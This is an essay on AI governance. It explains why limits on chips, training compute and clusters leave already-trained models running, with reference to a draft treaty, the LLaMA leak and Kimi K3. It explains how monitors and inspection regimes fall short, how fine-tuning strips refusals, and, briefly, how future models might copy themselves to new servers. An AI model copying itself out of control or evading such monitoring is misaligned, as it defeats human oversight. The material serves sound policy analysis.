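# What Limits on AI Chips and Training Can Do About Models That Already Exist

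## Why a limit on inputs does not reach a finished model

Most plans to restrain artificial intelligence by law or treaty limit what developers need to build it: specialised chips, the factories that make them, the data centers that house them, electric power, and the total computation a developer may use on one system. Such a rule is an input limit, and it does not cover what a finished system can do. Governments have good reason to start with inputs, since only a handful of companies make advanced chips and a hundred thousand of them are hard to hide.

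A finished AI model is a computer file. Anyone who has the file can copy it in an afternoon and run it on a tiny fraction of the hardware used to train it. Even an input limit that works exactly as intended therefore leaves existing models (those whose training ended before the limit took effect) in place. Recalling them would require bringing every copy back under control or taking it out of use, which an input limit does not do.

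### Weights, training and inference

Today's leading models are neural networks, programs that pass data through layers of simple connected units. Each connection has a strength, recorded as a number called a weight. A large model can have trillions of weights, and a file containing them holds nearly everything the developer paid for in training.

Training sets the weights. For each batch of examples, the computer runs them through the network, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and adjusts each weight slightly according to how much it contributed to the error. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes two stages. The first, pre-training, covers billions or trillions of examples and occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for weeks or months. The second, post-training, is any further training that refines the model, and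 it uses a more moderate amount of computation. The report estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

Inference is the use of a model after training. The network computes its answer to a question piece by piece without changing the weights, so the model file is the same after a million questions as it was before.

Training needs so many chips because the work is enormous and developers want it done quickly. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives 2.1 million chip-hours for training a model that then fits on a single chip. One chip would have needed about 240 years to do that training, while ten thousand chips sharing the work perfectly would need about nine days. For the largest models, *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) gives 10,000 to 100,000 chips for training and only a few for running the model. Barnett works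 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley group that designs plans for halting AI development. The research group Epoch AI gives a higher figure for running a model, a few dozen chips per copy, against tens of thousands for training. Either way, the gap is roughly a thousandfold or more. It causes most of the difficulty, because regulators who look only for clusters big enough to train a frontier model will miss nearly every cluster big enough to run one.

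### Where input limits act

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) makes the case for regulating chips. Large clusters are detectable because they fill buildings and draw a great deal of power. Hardware is excludable, meaning a seller can refuse to ship it. Computation is easy to count, and a few firms dominate the key steps of the supply chain. The same paper acknowledges that restricting access to trained models is much harder. A trained model is a file, so it lacks the physical form and scarcity that make chips a good target.

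A government can intervene at several points along the chain, beginning with the factories. The commentary to a model treaty on the website If Anyone Builds It notes that Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC holds around 90 percent of the market for fabricating the most advanced logic chips, and that one company, ASML, makes the lithography machines needed to fabricate them. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) outlines a moratorium under which states stop producing new AI chips altogether. This is attractive because rivals could use satellite images and electricity use to check that a factory was closed, without inspecting anyone's software.

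The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that these controls assume it is possible to verify who uses a chip, and for what, after it is sold, but provide no way to do so.

Senator Bernie Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, a US bill of 2026, would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centers. It covers any site that develops or operates AI models at scale, as well as sites above 20 megawatts that have high enough power per server rack or use certain kinds of liquid cooling. The moratorium would end only after Congress had passed laws that, among other things, required federal approval of AI products before release. The bill therefore uses a limit on inputs as leverage to get a rule about products. Until then, data centers already in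 operation could keep running the models they have.

Power use is also evidence, though it is crude. A meter reveals a large computing site, but Ansari notes that it cannot by itself distinguish AI training from other uses, such as climate simulation.

The last possible limit is on the training run itself, whose size regulators measure in FLOP (one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers). The European Union's AI Act attaches extra duties to models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Developers may exceed that threshold, whereas treaty drafts propose actual ceilings. Ansari found that existing laws rely on figures that developers report themselves, and that none of the jurisdictions surveyed has an independent technical check. A ceiling on training also requires someone to tell training from inference. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation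 of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) starts its chip monitoring with that distinction.

### Stock and flow

The ordinary bookkeeping of stocks and flows fits the problem well. The stock is the set of capable models already in someone's hands. Each year developers add to it, and in principle something could also subtract from it:

stock at year's end = stock at the start + additions − removals

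A limit on inputs slows the development of new models but probably does not stop it, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At the lowest rate, a developer who stayed under a fixed FLOP ceiling for two years could then match a model that would have needed nine times the ceiling when it took effect. This is why some proposals restrict research on training methods as well as chips.

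Almost no finished models disappear. Weights do not wear out with time or use, whereas the chips they run on typically last only a few years. Newer models soon overtake old ones when there is no limit, but an effective limit keeps the last models finished before it at or near the top for as long as it holds. This gives people more reason to keep those models, share them and work on them.

Copying a model adds to the number of holders without any training or chip production. Barnett puts the weights of the top open models at around 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. A line that carries 1 gigabit per second can send them in 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours, and the sender keeps the original. If every holder sent the file to one new person in each round at that speed, there would be 1,024 copies after ten rounds, in a little over 22 hours.

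Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem, arguing that even a developer who wanted to destroy a model would have trouble proving it had done so, because training spreads the weights across many chips and saves many versions of them. For an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may download, Bengio and colleagues see no way to roll back all the copies. Hosting sites can take down the download page, which hinders casual users but does much less to stop someone who already has the file or knows where to find it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also treats the spread of risk after a release as irreversible.

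How much an input limit helps depends on whether dangerous systems already exist. If they do, Barnett and colleagues write, governments would have to concentrate on inference, and restrictions on training would matter less. An input limit is therefore most useful to someone who thinks that today's models are tolerable but the next ones may not be.

### Copies still need chips

A file on a disk does nothing until a chip runs it, so hardware limits keep some hold on existing models after all. Epoch AI offers a simple formula for the amount of work a model can do:

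output ∝ I × T^c

Here T is the computation used to train the model, I is the computation used to run it, and c is a constant that Epoch AI estimates at around 1, with substantial uncertainty. Once a model exists, its T is fixed and its output is proportional to I, so halving the chips that run it halves the work it does.

The formula also shows that two input limits can have quite different effects. A ceiling on training runs holds down T for future models, but I keeps growing with every new data center, so existing models do more work each year. A freeze on chip production also holds down I, which restricts how many copies can run at once. Neither limit changes an existing model's file.

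Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that the chips used to train a frontier model could afterwards run millions of copies of it. If each copy uses a hundred times as much computation on its answers, the same chips can run only a hundredth as many copies. But the extra computation can also make the answers better. By Forethought's rule of thumb, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP and given 10,000 times the usual inference computation might perform like one trained with nearly 10^27 FLOP. An existing model could therefore perform like one trained with more computation than a limit allows, without any further training.

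MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* disputes how far this goes. In the data it examines, returns diminish and performance levels off in every release period. Forethought also reports such plateaus, but expects developers to keep raising them. Whoever is right, these performance gains require chips, so a limit on hardware restrains them in a way that a limit on training does not.

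A shortage of chips most limits uses that need many copies of a model, such as replacing a workforce or automating a large research program, and hardly affects a person who needs only one copy.

### Changing a model, or passing on its ability

Fine-tuning means training a model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples to add or change abilities. A hospital might fine-tune a general model to write up medical notes. The same procedure can undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Someone with the model's weights can do this privately on their own hardware. Some companies also sell fine-tuning as a service while keeping the weights private, and they can see what a customer asks for and turn it down.

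Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. It requires the teacher's answers but not its weights, so a customer with ordinary access to a closed model can use it to pass on abilities to another model. Bengio and colleagues observe that distillation cannot directly advance the best models, because it requires a teacher that already exists, but that it can speed the spread of what those models can do. A student trained after an input limit took effect can therefore get most of its ability from models that predate the limit, and its own training may be small enough to fall below any ceiling.

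### Three questions for every case

Whether the limit is on chips or on plutonium, its effect on what already exists turns on the same three points.

One company may hold the only copies of a finished model, run it on its own servers and sell access. In other cases, a group of partners may hold copies, or anyone with an internet connection may be able to get one. Theft can move a model from one group to another without notice. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025, but they doubted that current security would stop the most capable attackers.

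Running or improving a copy of a model always takes chips and power, in amounts that range from a single card to a room full of servers. Improving it may also take skilled people, good training examples or continued access to a teacher model, and a government might be able to withhold any of these.

Whether a rule can reach a finished model depends on who holds it. Regulators can find and penalize a company that keeps its weights private, and the company can change or withdraw the model for all its customers at once. A foreign government will comply only if it has agreed to, or if others can put enough pressure on it. It may be impossible even to list the people who have downloaded a model's weights. When OpenAI published weights in August 2025, it acknowledged that it could not add safeguards or revoke access after release, so an order to OpenAI would not change the downloaded copies.

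## A draft treaty that lets existing models run

In November 2025, four researchers at MIRI, Aaron Scher, David Abecassis, Peter Barnett and Brian Abeyta, published a complete draft treaty to halt the development of more capable AI, though they did not expect governments to adopt it soon. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* has fifteen articles, many of them modeled on nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. It aims to prevent artificial superintelligence, meaning AI with enough superhuman ability to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The treaty places strict limits on new models, but anyone who holds a model on the day it takes effect may keep running that model.

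The United States and China would lead and would form an Executive Council in which each has a veto. The Coalition Technical Body, a staff of inspectors and analysts, would do the daily work. Other states would join later, pressured by sanctions if necessary.

### What the draft limits

The treaty's main rule bans training any model with more than 10^24 FLOP. Developers who plan a run above 10^22 FLOP must report it beforehand, show inspectors their code and data, and use only training techniques on an approved list. They also need written permission from American and Chinese inspectors who are on site. Runs below 10^22 FLOP don't need permission. Post-training has a separate ceiling of 10^23 FLOP, which is the limit that applies to existing models.

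Scher and colleagues set the main ceiling slightly below the frontier at the time. They estimate that training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, took 3 × 10^24 FLOP and that training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took about 5 × 10^24, so the treaty would have forbidden both runs. They would have preferred to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

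The hardware rule covers clusters larger than 16 H100-equivalents. A cluster of that size cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* of the draft compares it to the equipment of a well-funded university lab. States would have 120 days to find every larger cluster and bring it into a facility open to inspection. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. Chip factories could keep producing, and inspectors would track each AI chip from fabrication to installation. The Executive Council could limit annual production but would not have to, so the supply of chips for running existing models could keep growing.

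Companies may keep running existing services such as ChatGPT, so inspectors at these facilities only have to establish that nobody is using the chips for forbidden training. With 2025 methods, chips that train a model together exchange far more data than chips that answer questions, and inspectors can use this difference. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes blocks of 128 chips with fast links inside each block and a slow link to the outside. The slow link can carry text but not the updates that chips swap during training, so the site can serve users but cannot efficiently join a large training run.

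If inspectors cannot get enough assurance at a site, the owner must switch off the chips there. A state that withdraws from the treaty must surrender or disable its larger clusters, so that it can no longer deploy models above the thresholds. In both cases the treaty stops existing models from running by disabling or removing hardware, and leaves the model files in place.

### Why old models fall under the post-training cap

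Article II of the draft defines post-training more broadly than usual, to include any training of a model created before the treaty took effect, whatever its developer calls it. Without this clause, a company could resume pre-training a model already trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP and claim the full allowance of 10^24 FLOP for the new run. The clause lowers that allowance to 10^23 FLOP.

Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP in mid-2025. MIRI adds that about 30 had passed 10^25, beginning with GPT-4. Developers had published the weights of many of the models above 10^24. Scher and colleagues conclude that governments cannot feasibly prevent people from using these open models, but think governments can prevent large modifications to them. The draft treaty therefore caps post-training, since large modifications take many chips, which inspectors can look for.

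The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, one of the precedents cited for the draft AI treaty, set limits below what the great powers already had and named the ships that each navy would scrap. The draft AI treaty also sets a ceiling below the existing frontier, but it makes a large concession by not listing any models to scrap.

The cap allows a good deal of further training. For a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, an extra 10^23 is 1 percent of the original compute. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each token (a word or a piece of one). Someone with a 70-billion-weight model could therefore train it on about 24 billion tokens before reaching the reporting threshold of 10^22 FLOP, and on about 240 billion before reaching the cap. That is more than enough to adapt a model to a company's documents or remove its refusals. The cap would prevent a long continuation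 of pre-training, or the kind of large reinforcement learning run that developers now use to teach models to reason and use tools.

The wording of Article II also leaves a gap, because the cap applies to each post-training run separately and not to the total across successive runs on the same model. An owner could train a model with a little under 10^22 FLOP, save the result and begin again, and no run would need approval. The draft leaves many details to annexes, which could include a rule on cumulative totals. Inspectors could enforce that rule at the facilities they visit, but elsewhere enforcement would depend on records that only the owner has.

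### What sixteen chips can do

The notes to Article V work out how fast an uninspected cluster could train. An H100 performs at most 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and about twice as many on 8-bit numbers. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit training at half the maximum speed, which brings the figure back to 990 trillion per chip. Sixteen chips then perform 1.58 × 10^16 operations a second, and

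10^22 ÷ (1.58 × 10^16) ≈ 631,000 seconds ≈ 7.3 days

The other times follow by multiplication. In the table, the row for 16 chips is the largest cluster that could stay outside inspection.

| H100-equivalents | Days to 10^22 FLOP (reporting begins) | Days to 10^23 FLOP (post-training cap) | Days to 10^24 FLOP (training ceiling) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 117 | 1,169 | 11,691 |
| 8 | 15 | 146 | 1,461 |
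| 16 | 7.3 | 73 | 731 |
| 100 | 1.2 | 12 | 117 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 12 |

The cluster limit and the training ceiling work well together for new models. Someone cheating with 16 chips would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, and the resulting model would be comparable to those near the frontier in 2025.

The chip limit works much less well for existing models. The same cluster reaches the post-training cap in 73 days, so in a year its owner could do five times the permitted amount of further training without owning enough chips to require inspection. For reaching the cap to take two years, every cluster above 1.6 H100-equivalents would have to be inspected. Scher and colleagues consider lowering the limit to 8 H100-equivalents, which would give 146 days, but they expect finding clusters to become quite difficult below about 100 chips. They estimate that smugglers have already brought between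 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, and smuggled chips leave fewer sales records to follow.

A cheat would need longer than these times suggest, because reinforcement learning often leaves chips idle. Training a model also takes several times the memory that running it does, so 16 chips could not retrain every weight of the largest open models. Someone working on a mid-sized model would have fewer of these problems. The cap would therefore constrain the large companies, whose chips would sit in declared facilities. Enforcing it against a private owner with half a million dollars of equipment would depend on informers, sales records and the fear of punishment.

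Several small owners could also pool their chips over the internet. The draft treats chips that work together as one cluster wherever they are, and it bans research on methods that would make training on scattered chips efficient. Barnett thinks progress on such methods would be difficult to reverse. Among other remedies, Barnett considers limiting the memory of uninspected clusters, which would also restrict which existing models they could run.

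### The premise of August 2025

Letting people run old models is safe only if those models cannot do great harm or help build something that could. In the notes to Article VII, Scher and colleagues wrote that, as of August 2025, existing models did not obviously seem capable enough to substantially advance the creation of superintelligence just by running. They added that governments would have to control inference as well as training once a model could cause a catastrophe through inference or automate a substantial part of AI development.

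Evidence from the autumn of 2026 puts that judgment in serious doubt. In September, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. People supervised the work, and Anthropic based the estimate on ratings by its own models, so the exact share is uncertain. The evaluation group METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes 50 percent of the time. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, METR reported that public models had reached up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks with checkable answers, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

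Neither figure proves that a copy of such a model on private hardware could do much for AI research. Claude is used at a company with enormous clusters for its experiments, while someone breaking the treaty would have sixteen chips. But researchers often try out new training methods on small models first. Sixteen chips could run a thousand experiments of 10^19 FLOP each in a week, and a more efficient training method would let the next violator do more with the same number of chips.

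Anthropic runs Claude in large data centers, which the treaty would already place under inspection, so governments could add rules about its use there. They could not do the same for every copy of an open-weight model that was as capable at research. The draft's lenient rule for old models made sense for the models of August 2025. If governments adopted it unchanged at the end of 2026, it would cover models that do a substantial part of a leading company's research.

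Barnett, one of the draft's four authors, sets a lower threshold in *The Closing Window*, arguing that inference monitoring becomes necessary once anyone has trained a "catastrophically dangerous" model, even if the developer never releases it. The term covers models that could cause catastrophe themselves, models that could substantially help to build such a model, and models that someone could modify into either kind. By that standard, testing an old model has to cover what 73 days of further training could make of it, as well as what it can do now.

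### Why inference is harder to monitor than training

Barnett describes two ways to monitor inference. Inspectors could look for forbidden work, such as designing biological weapons or researching more capable AI. Or they could require proof that chips run only approved models.

Some AI companies already screen their users' requests for signs of weapons work, though Scher and colleagues consider it unclear how complete that screening is. AI research would be harder to detect. A request to speed up a piece of numerical code might come from a weather service or from someone developing a better training method, and the code might look much the same. Slowing the links between chips doesn't help either, because it separates training from inference but doesn't distinguish one use of inference from another.

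If models were approved one by one, inspectors wouldn't have to read anyone's requests, but they would have to know what is running on every cluster that could hold one copy of a dangerous model. Barnett thinks such a model would very likely fit on a cluster small enough to escape inspection under the draft.

Scher and Thiergart identify the same difficulty, that monitoring a model's inference requires knowing about all of it. They see promise in keeping the weights from ever leaving a secure data center and monitoring that data center closely. This is a reasonable plan for a model whose weights have stayed in one place, but it comes too late for one whose weights are already on the internet.

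*Beyond Training* (Ansari 2026), the most systematic survey of the available tools, rates twenty mechanisms for monitoring, verifying or restricting inference. Fifteen of them rest on technology that large providers already use commercially. The ratings drop unless the company running the model cooperates and its users have modest skills. None of the twenty is rated adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself, since such a state could, for example, lie about which model it is running. Fine-tuning can also remove the safeguards inside a model, though controls on the surrounding platform may survive. The ratings are largely one person's judgment (a second rater checked seven of the twenty and agreed exactly on five). Still, a treaty between rivals has to handle capable states that run models themselves, and no tool is rated adequate for that case.

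Monitoring each request also exposes what people ask, which a record of training runs does not. Ansari notes that the law on such monitoring lags well behind the technology.

Barnett concludes that never training dangerous models would be far easier than containing them afterward. If a dangerous model already exists, Barnett recommends immediately monitoring its developer's inference and watching for any attempt to move the weights out, since nobody can prove that a model is gone. Even that may fail if someone moved copies out before the monitoring began. Barnett also considers future models that could copy themselves to new servers without human help. The research organization RAND has examined responses to such models as extreme as electromagnetic pulses and a shutdown of the global internet, but Barnett doubts that even these would be enough.

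### How fixed thresholds wear down

A fixed ceiling on training operations gets looser every year as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues assume that the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, the slowest of the rates Barnett cites, and they chose 10^24 FLOP partly to leave a margin for this. At that rate, it fell by a factor of a little over four in the sixteen months from August 2025 to December 2026. A developer who stayed just under the ceiling today could expect roughly the capability that 4 × 10^24 FLOP produced in August 2025. The draft gives about that figure for DeepSeek-R1, which was then close to the frontier, so the margin is already gone. At the fastest rate Barnett cites, sixtyfold a year, the factor would be more than 200.

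The limit on uninspected clusters weakens in the same way. To give the same protection against new models, the limit would have to fall from 16 chips to about five after one year and about two after two years. After three years, even one H100 would exceed it. Inspectors would then have to check ordinary computers, which Scher and colleagues regard as perhaps impossible and certainly undesirable. Progress also comes in jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of average progress.

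To slow this erosion, the draft bans research on more efficient training. Governments would verify the ban by interviewing researchers, tracking where they work and placing auditors in some organizations. This is conceivable because the group is small. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff. Barnett points out that restrictions on human researchers would be far less effective if AI systems could do the research. The research ban therefore depends on the same premise as the permission to run old models, and becomes less effective as that premise becomes less true.

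Extra inference also weakens the draft's training ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, because a model trained at that ceiling can sometimes use it to match one trained with far more compute. None of the three regimes Ansari compares (the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom) imposes any duty on inference. Barnett sees a partial safeguard, because inference on a dangerous scale may need clusters large enough that inspectors would already be monitoring them.

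An old model can also improve without any change to its weights. Scher and colleagues would have the Coalition Technical Body track new prompting methods, which are better ways of giving a model a task. Their ban on research also covers inference algorithms. Neither measure would stop people from using a prompting method that had already been published.

The usual answer to the erosion of training thresholds is to revise them regularly. Under the draft, the head of the Coalition Technical Body can change a threshold immediately in an emergency. After thirty days, the change needs the approval of both the United States and China. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, report proposals for revision every year and even every couple of months. Revision can keep a threshold in step with research, but it does nothing about models trained legally under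 an earlier, higher threshold. Each time governments lower the threshold, more models that exceed it stay in use.

### Two treaties with different rules for old models

Proposals differ on how much training should trigger regulation. Scholefield and colleagues found thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range. For existing models, though, the threshold matters less than which acts a treaty forbids.

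Miotti and Wasil (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, propose the same ceiling as the MIRI draft, 10^24 FLOP, but a much broader ban. Their Article II would have states prohibit the "development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of any system above the ceiling, by both civilians and armed forces. Once such a treaty took effect, it would be illegal to run or even keep any of the 50 to 100 models that Scher and colleagues counted in 2025. Anyone using a system between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP would have to show that they followed suitable safeguards.

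On paper, the draft recalls existing models, but its enforcement articles are much less ambitious. States would report large concentrations of advanced hardware, let inspectors verify the reports, and prepare emergency plans to halt a training run or cut off online access to a dangerous model. These steps could close down a commercial service such as ChatGPT, because its owner has a known address and needs a great many chips, but they would not detect a model file saved on a private disk. When the draft appeared in November 2023, the gap between the ban and its enforcement was smaller because far fewer models had passed 10^24 FLOP.

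Miotti and Wasil expect the parties to their treaty to review the ceiling at least once a year and lower it as methods improve. Each reduction would make it illegal to possess models that people had legally downloaded the year before. This would close the gap that the MIRI draft leaves open, but it would also turn a large and mostly unknown group of people into offenders.

The 2025 version of *Keep the Future Human*, an essay the physicist Anthony Aguirre first published in 2023, includes a worked example with two caps. One limits training to 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times the ceiling in the other two treaties. The other limits the speed at which an AI system may run to 10^20 operations a second, which is about 100,000 H100 chips at full speed by the MIRI draft's figure. This cap would restrain an existing model running on an entire giant data center, but a copy on sixteen chips would run at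 less than a six-thousandth of the permitted speed.

Aguirre counts computation strictly but sets a high cap. A fine-tuned model's total includes all the computation that went into the original, plus whatever the fine-tuning added. The total for a model trained on a stronger model's outputs includes the stronger model's total as well as its own. Nobody could therefore escape the cap by splitting the work into many small runs, which the wording of the MIRI draft seems to allow. But the cap is high enough to undo much of the benefit of strict counting. Under Aguirre's rule, an owner of gpt-oss-120b could add almost 10^27 FLOP of further training, about ten thousand times what the MIRI draft permits.

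*Keep the Future Human* goes further than either treaty by using the chip itself as a control. Aguirre proposes chips that perform a set amount of work and then need a fresh license from a regulator. If the regulator withheld the license, whatever model was running would stop, old or new, and nobody would have to find the file. He suggests that software updates to existing chips could provide much of this, with sturdier versions in later generations. Scher and colleagues are skeptical about the existing chips, because owners could decline the update and current chips probably could not resist a determined state. They think secure monitoring built into chips might need two to five more years of development. Until then, licensing would miss the chips on which people now run open models.

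The essay also proposes a liability rule that doesn't depend on controlling chips. Aguirre would have the law treat operating highly capable, general and autonomous AI as an "abnormally dangerous" activity, so that whoever trains or runs such a system pays for the harm it does, even if they weren't careless. The rule would apply equally to old and new models. It would put the most pressure on companies with assets and a reputation to lose, and the least on someone running a copy anonymously.

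### The cost of a slow agreement

Such a treaty needs both the United States and China. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause alone would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pact between the two countries without worldwide enforcement would gain perhaps a couple of years. In mid-2025 they judged that neither government was worried enough to agree to a halt. In 2026 MIRI still did not expect states to go straight to such a treaty, and Barnett thought it unlikely that leaders would accept such intrusive inspections. The START treaties are a hopeful precedent, since Washington and Moscow opened nuclear sites to each other's inspectors despite deep distrust.

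The draft therefore comes with a plan to reach the treaty in stages. The two governments would begin with a joint declaration on responsible AI and domestic chip tracking. They would then set up secure lines between officials, share confidential yearly reports on important systems and give advance notice of large training runs. The ceilings would take effect only after the governments had negotiated limits and tested inspection methods.

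Arms control has usually moved in such steps, and for missiles the delay did limited harm because negotiators could still agree to destroy those built in the meantime. The MIRI draft has no equivalent provision for models, so any model that developers finish during the early stages would count as an existing model and be allowed to run. If METR's doubling time of 3.6 months held through two years of talks, the length of the longest tasks that models could complete would grow about a hundredfold before the first ceiling applied.

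The ceiling of 10^24 FLOP applies only to training after the treaty takes effect, so a known starting date would give every developer a reason to finish its largest run before then. Negotiators could reduce the rush by applying the ceiling from the day talks began, but they would need a way to check compliance before inspectors arrived.

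## Published weights, from the LLaMA leak to Kimi K3

The MIRI draft lets people keep running old models partly because nobody knows how to take back published weights. The best-known attempt came in 2023, after the LLaMA leak.

### LLaMA, February to July 2023

On February 24, 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with between 7 and 65 billion weights. In *LLaMA*, Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) reported that the 13-billion version beat OpenAI's GPT-3, a model more than ten times its size, on most tests. The largest version took about 21 days to train on 2,048 chips, or roughly 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP, about half the ceiling in the draft treaty. Meta gave the weights only to researchers it approved case by case, under a license that ruled out commercial use.

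A week later, on March 3, somebody posted a BitTorrent link to the weights on the message board 4chan. With BitTorrent, everyone who downloads a file also sends pieces of it to others, so there is no central server to shut down. Somebody else proposed adding the link to Meta's LLaMA page on GitHub, a code-sharing site, to save the company bandwidth.

On March 6, Meta asked Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, to remove several pages that held the weights, and Hugging Face did so. On March 20, Meta sent GitHub a copyright notice against a script that fetched the weights from another server, and GitHub removed the script the next day. But the torrent kept running, so anyone who wanted the model could still get it.

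Modified versions followed within days. On March 10 the programmer Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, a program that ran LLaMA on an ordinary laptop by storing each weight less precisely, in 4 bits instead of 16. This cut the smallest model from about 14 gigabytes to about 3.5. On March 13 a group at Stanford released Alpaca, a version of LLaMA that followed instructions. They had made it for under $600 by training LLaMA on answers from an OpenAI model. Stanford soon took its public demonstration offline because of its running costs and false answers. By then other people had repeated the work from Stanford's published data, using a single consumer graphics card. By May hobbyists were publishing "uncensored" versions, trained on examples with the refusals taken out.

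The leak led to no known disaster, probably because a model of that size could do little damage in 2023. The takedowns would have worked no better against a more dangerous model. In June two US senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, wrote to Meta to ask how it had weighed the risks. In July Meta published the next version, Llama 2, which almost anyone could download and use commercially.

Meta has since pulled back from publishing weights. Epoch AI lists Meta's April 2026 model, Muse Spark, as available only through the company's own service. Most of the strongest open-weight models now come from China.

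### Kimi K3 and its license

The Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and put the weights online eleven days later. With 2.8 trillion weights, it was by far the largest model that anyone could download. Moonshot published results on 35 tests with the announcement. K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). Moonshot chose those tests, and K3 looked weaker on others. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, it did worse than an OpenAI model that was seven months old.

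The draft treaty would almost certainly have stopped Moonshot from training K3. The model uses 104 billion weights on each token, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the page that accompanies the weights. At six operations per weight for each token, training would have passed 10^24 FLOP after 1.6 trillion tokens, and Moonshot had trained an earlier model, K2, on about 15.5 trillion.

Moonshot AI's short license for Kimi K3 gives anyone free permission to use, copy, modify, fine-tune, redistribute and sell the weights. A company that sells access to the model must first reach a separate agreement with Moonshot if its corporate group has taken in more than $20 million over any twelve months. Products with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must display the name "Kimi K3". Neither condition applies to a company that uses the model only internally.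 Users must obey the law, but the license doesn't list forbidden purposes or let Moonshot revoke the permission.

Copies of K3 spread at once. On the day of release, Willison (2026) wrote in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that the download was 1.56 terabytes, which fits on a 2-terabyte drive. Willison counted seven providers already offering K3 on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models. Moonshot's page also links to ModelScope, a Chinese site much like Hugging Face. NVIDIA has published a version converted to its own number format. Dell lists K3 for customers who own its servers, and the cloud company Lambda gives its customers instructions for downloading their own copy.

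If Moonshot changed its mind about publishing Kimi K3, it could delete its pages, close its service and refuse further agreements to the large hosts that need one. Those hosts are easy to find and would probably comply. The converted versions and the copies on customers' machines would remain, and any holder could put the file online again. Meta had grounds for its takedown notices because its license did not let people pass LLaMA on, whereas Moonshot has given everyone that permission. A government could still outlaw hosting or possession, whatever the license allows.

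### The memory a copy needs

Anyone who wants to run K3 must fit all of it into the memory of their chips. The space it needs follows from the number of weights and the precision of each one:

memory in bytes = weights × bits per weight ÷ 8

At 4 bits per weight, K3 needs 2.8 × 10^12 × 4 ÷ 8 = 1.4 × 10^12 bytes, or 1.4 terabytes. The real file is about a tenth larger, averaging about 4.5 bits per weight, because the format adds a scaling factor for each small block of weights and keeps some parts of the network at higher precision.

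K3's design makes memory the main obstacle to running it. K3 is a mixture-of-experts model, so most of its weights are divided into 896 blocks, called experts, and only 16 of these are used for any one token. Computing each token therefore uses fewer than 4 percent of the weights, but the rest must stay in memory because the next token may need different experts.

A rule that counts chips by computing speed does not measure their memory. NVIDIA lists its H100 chip at a peak of 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations a second with 80 gigabytes of memory, and the later H200 at the same peak speed with 141 gigabytes. (Both peaks assume a shortcut that skips zeros; without it, the speed is half as high.) Sixteen of either chip count as 16 H100-equivalents, the largest cluster that the MIRI draft leaves uninspected.

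| Cluster | Speed in H100-equivalents | Total memory | Room left after loading K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 16 | 1.28 TB | none (0.28 TB short) |
| 16 H200s | 16 | 2.26 TB | 0.70 TB |
| 8 B300s | about 18 | 2.30 TB | 0.74 TB |
| 32 H100s | 32 | 2.56 TB | 1.00 TB |

Practice matches this fairly well. vLLM's *Kimi-K3* (2026), a set of instructions from the makers of a widely used program for running models, gives a setup for sixteen H200s and marks that hardware as verified. SGLang's *Kimi K3*, from a rival program, lists setups for sixteen H200s, 32 H100s or eight of the newer B300s, though its developers had not finished checking the H100 and H200 setups on the final weights. The cloud company Hyperstack ran K3 on 32 H100s the day after the release, renting them for $64 an hour in total. NVIDIA's *Kimi K3* recommends 32 H200s, which would leave a business much more room for its customers'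 requests.

The owner of sixteen H200s could therefore very probably run K3 without being inspected. Eight B300s have about as much memory but fall just above the limit. The draft sets that limit to stop secret training, where speed matters most, and it catches copies of K3 only by accident.

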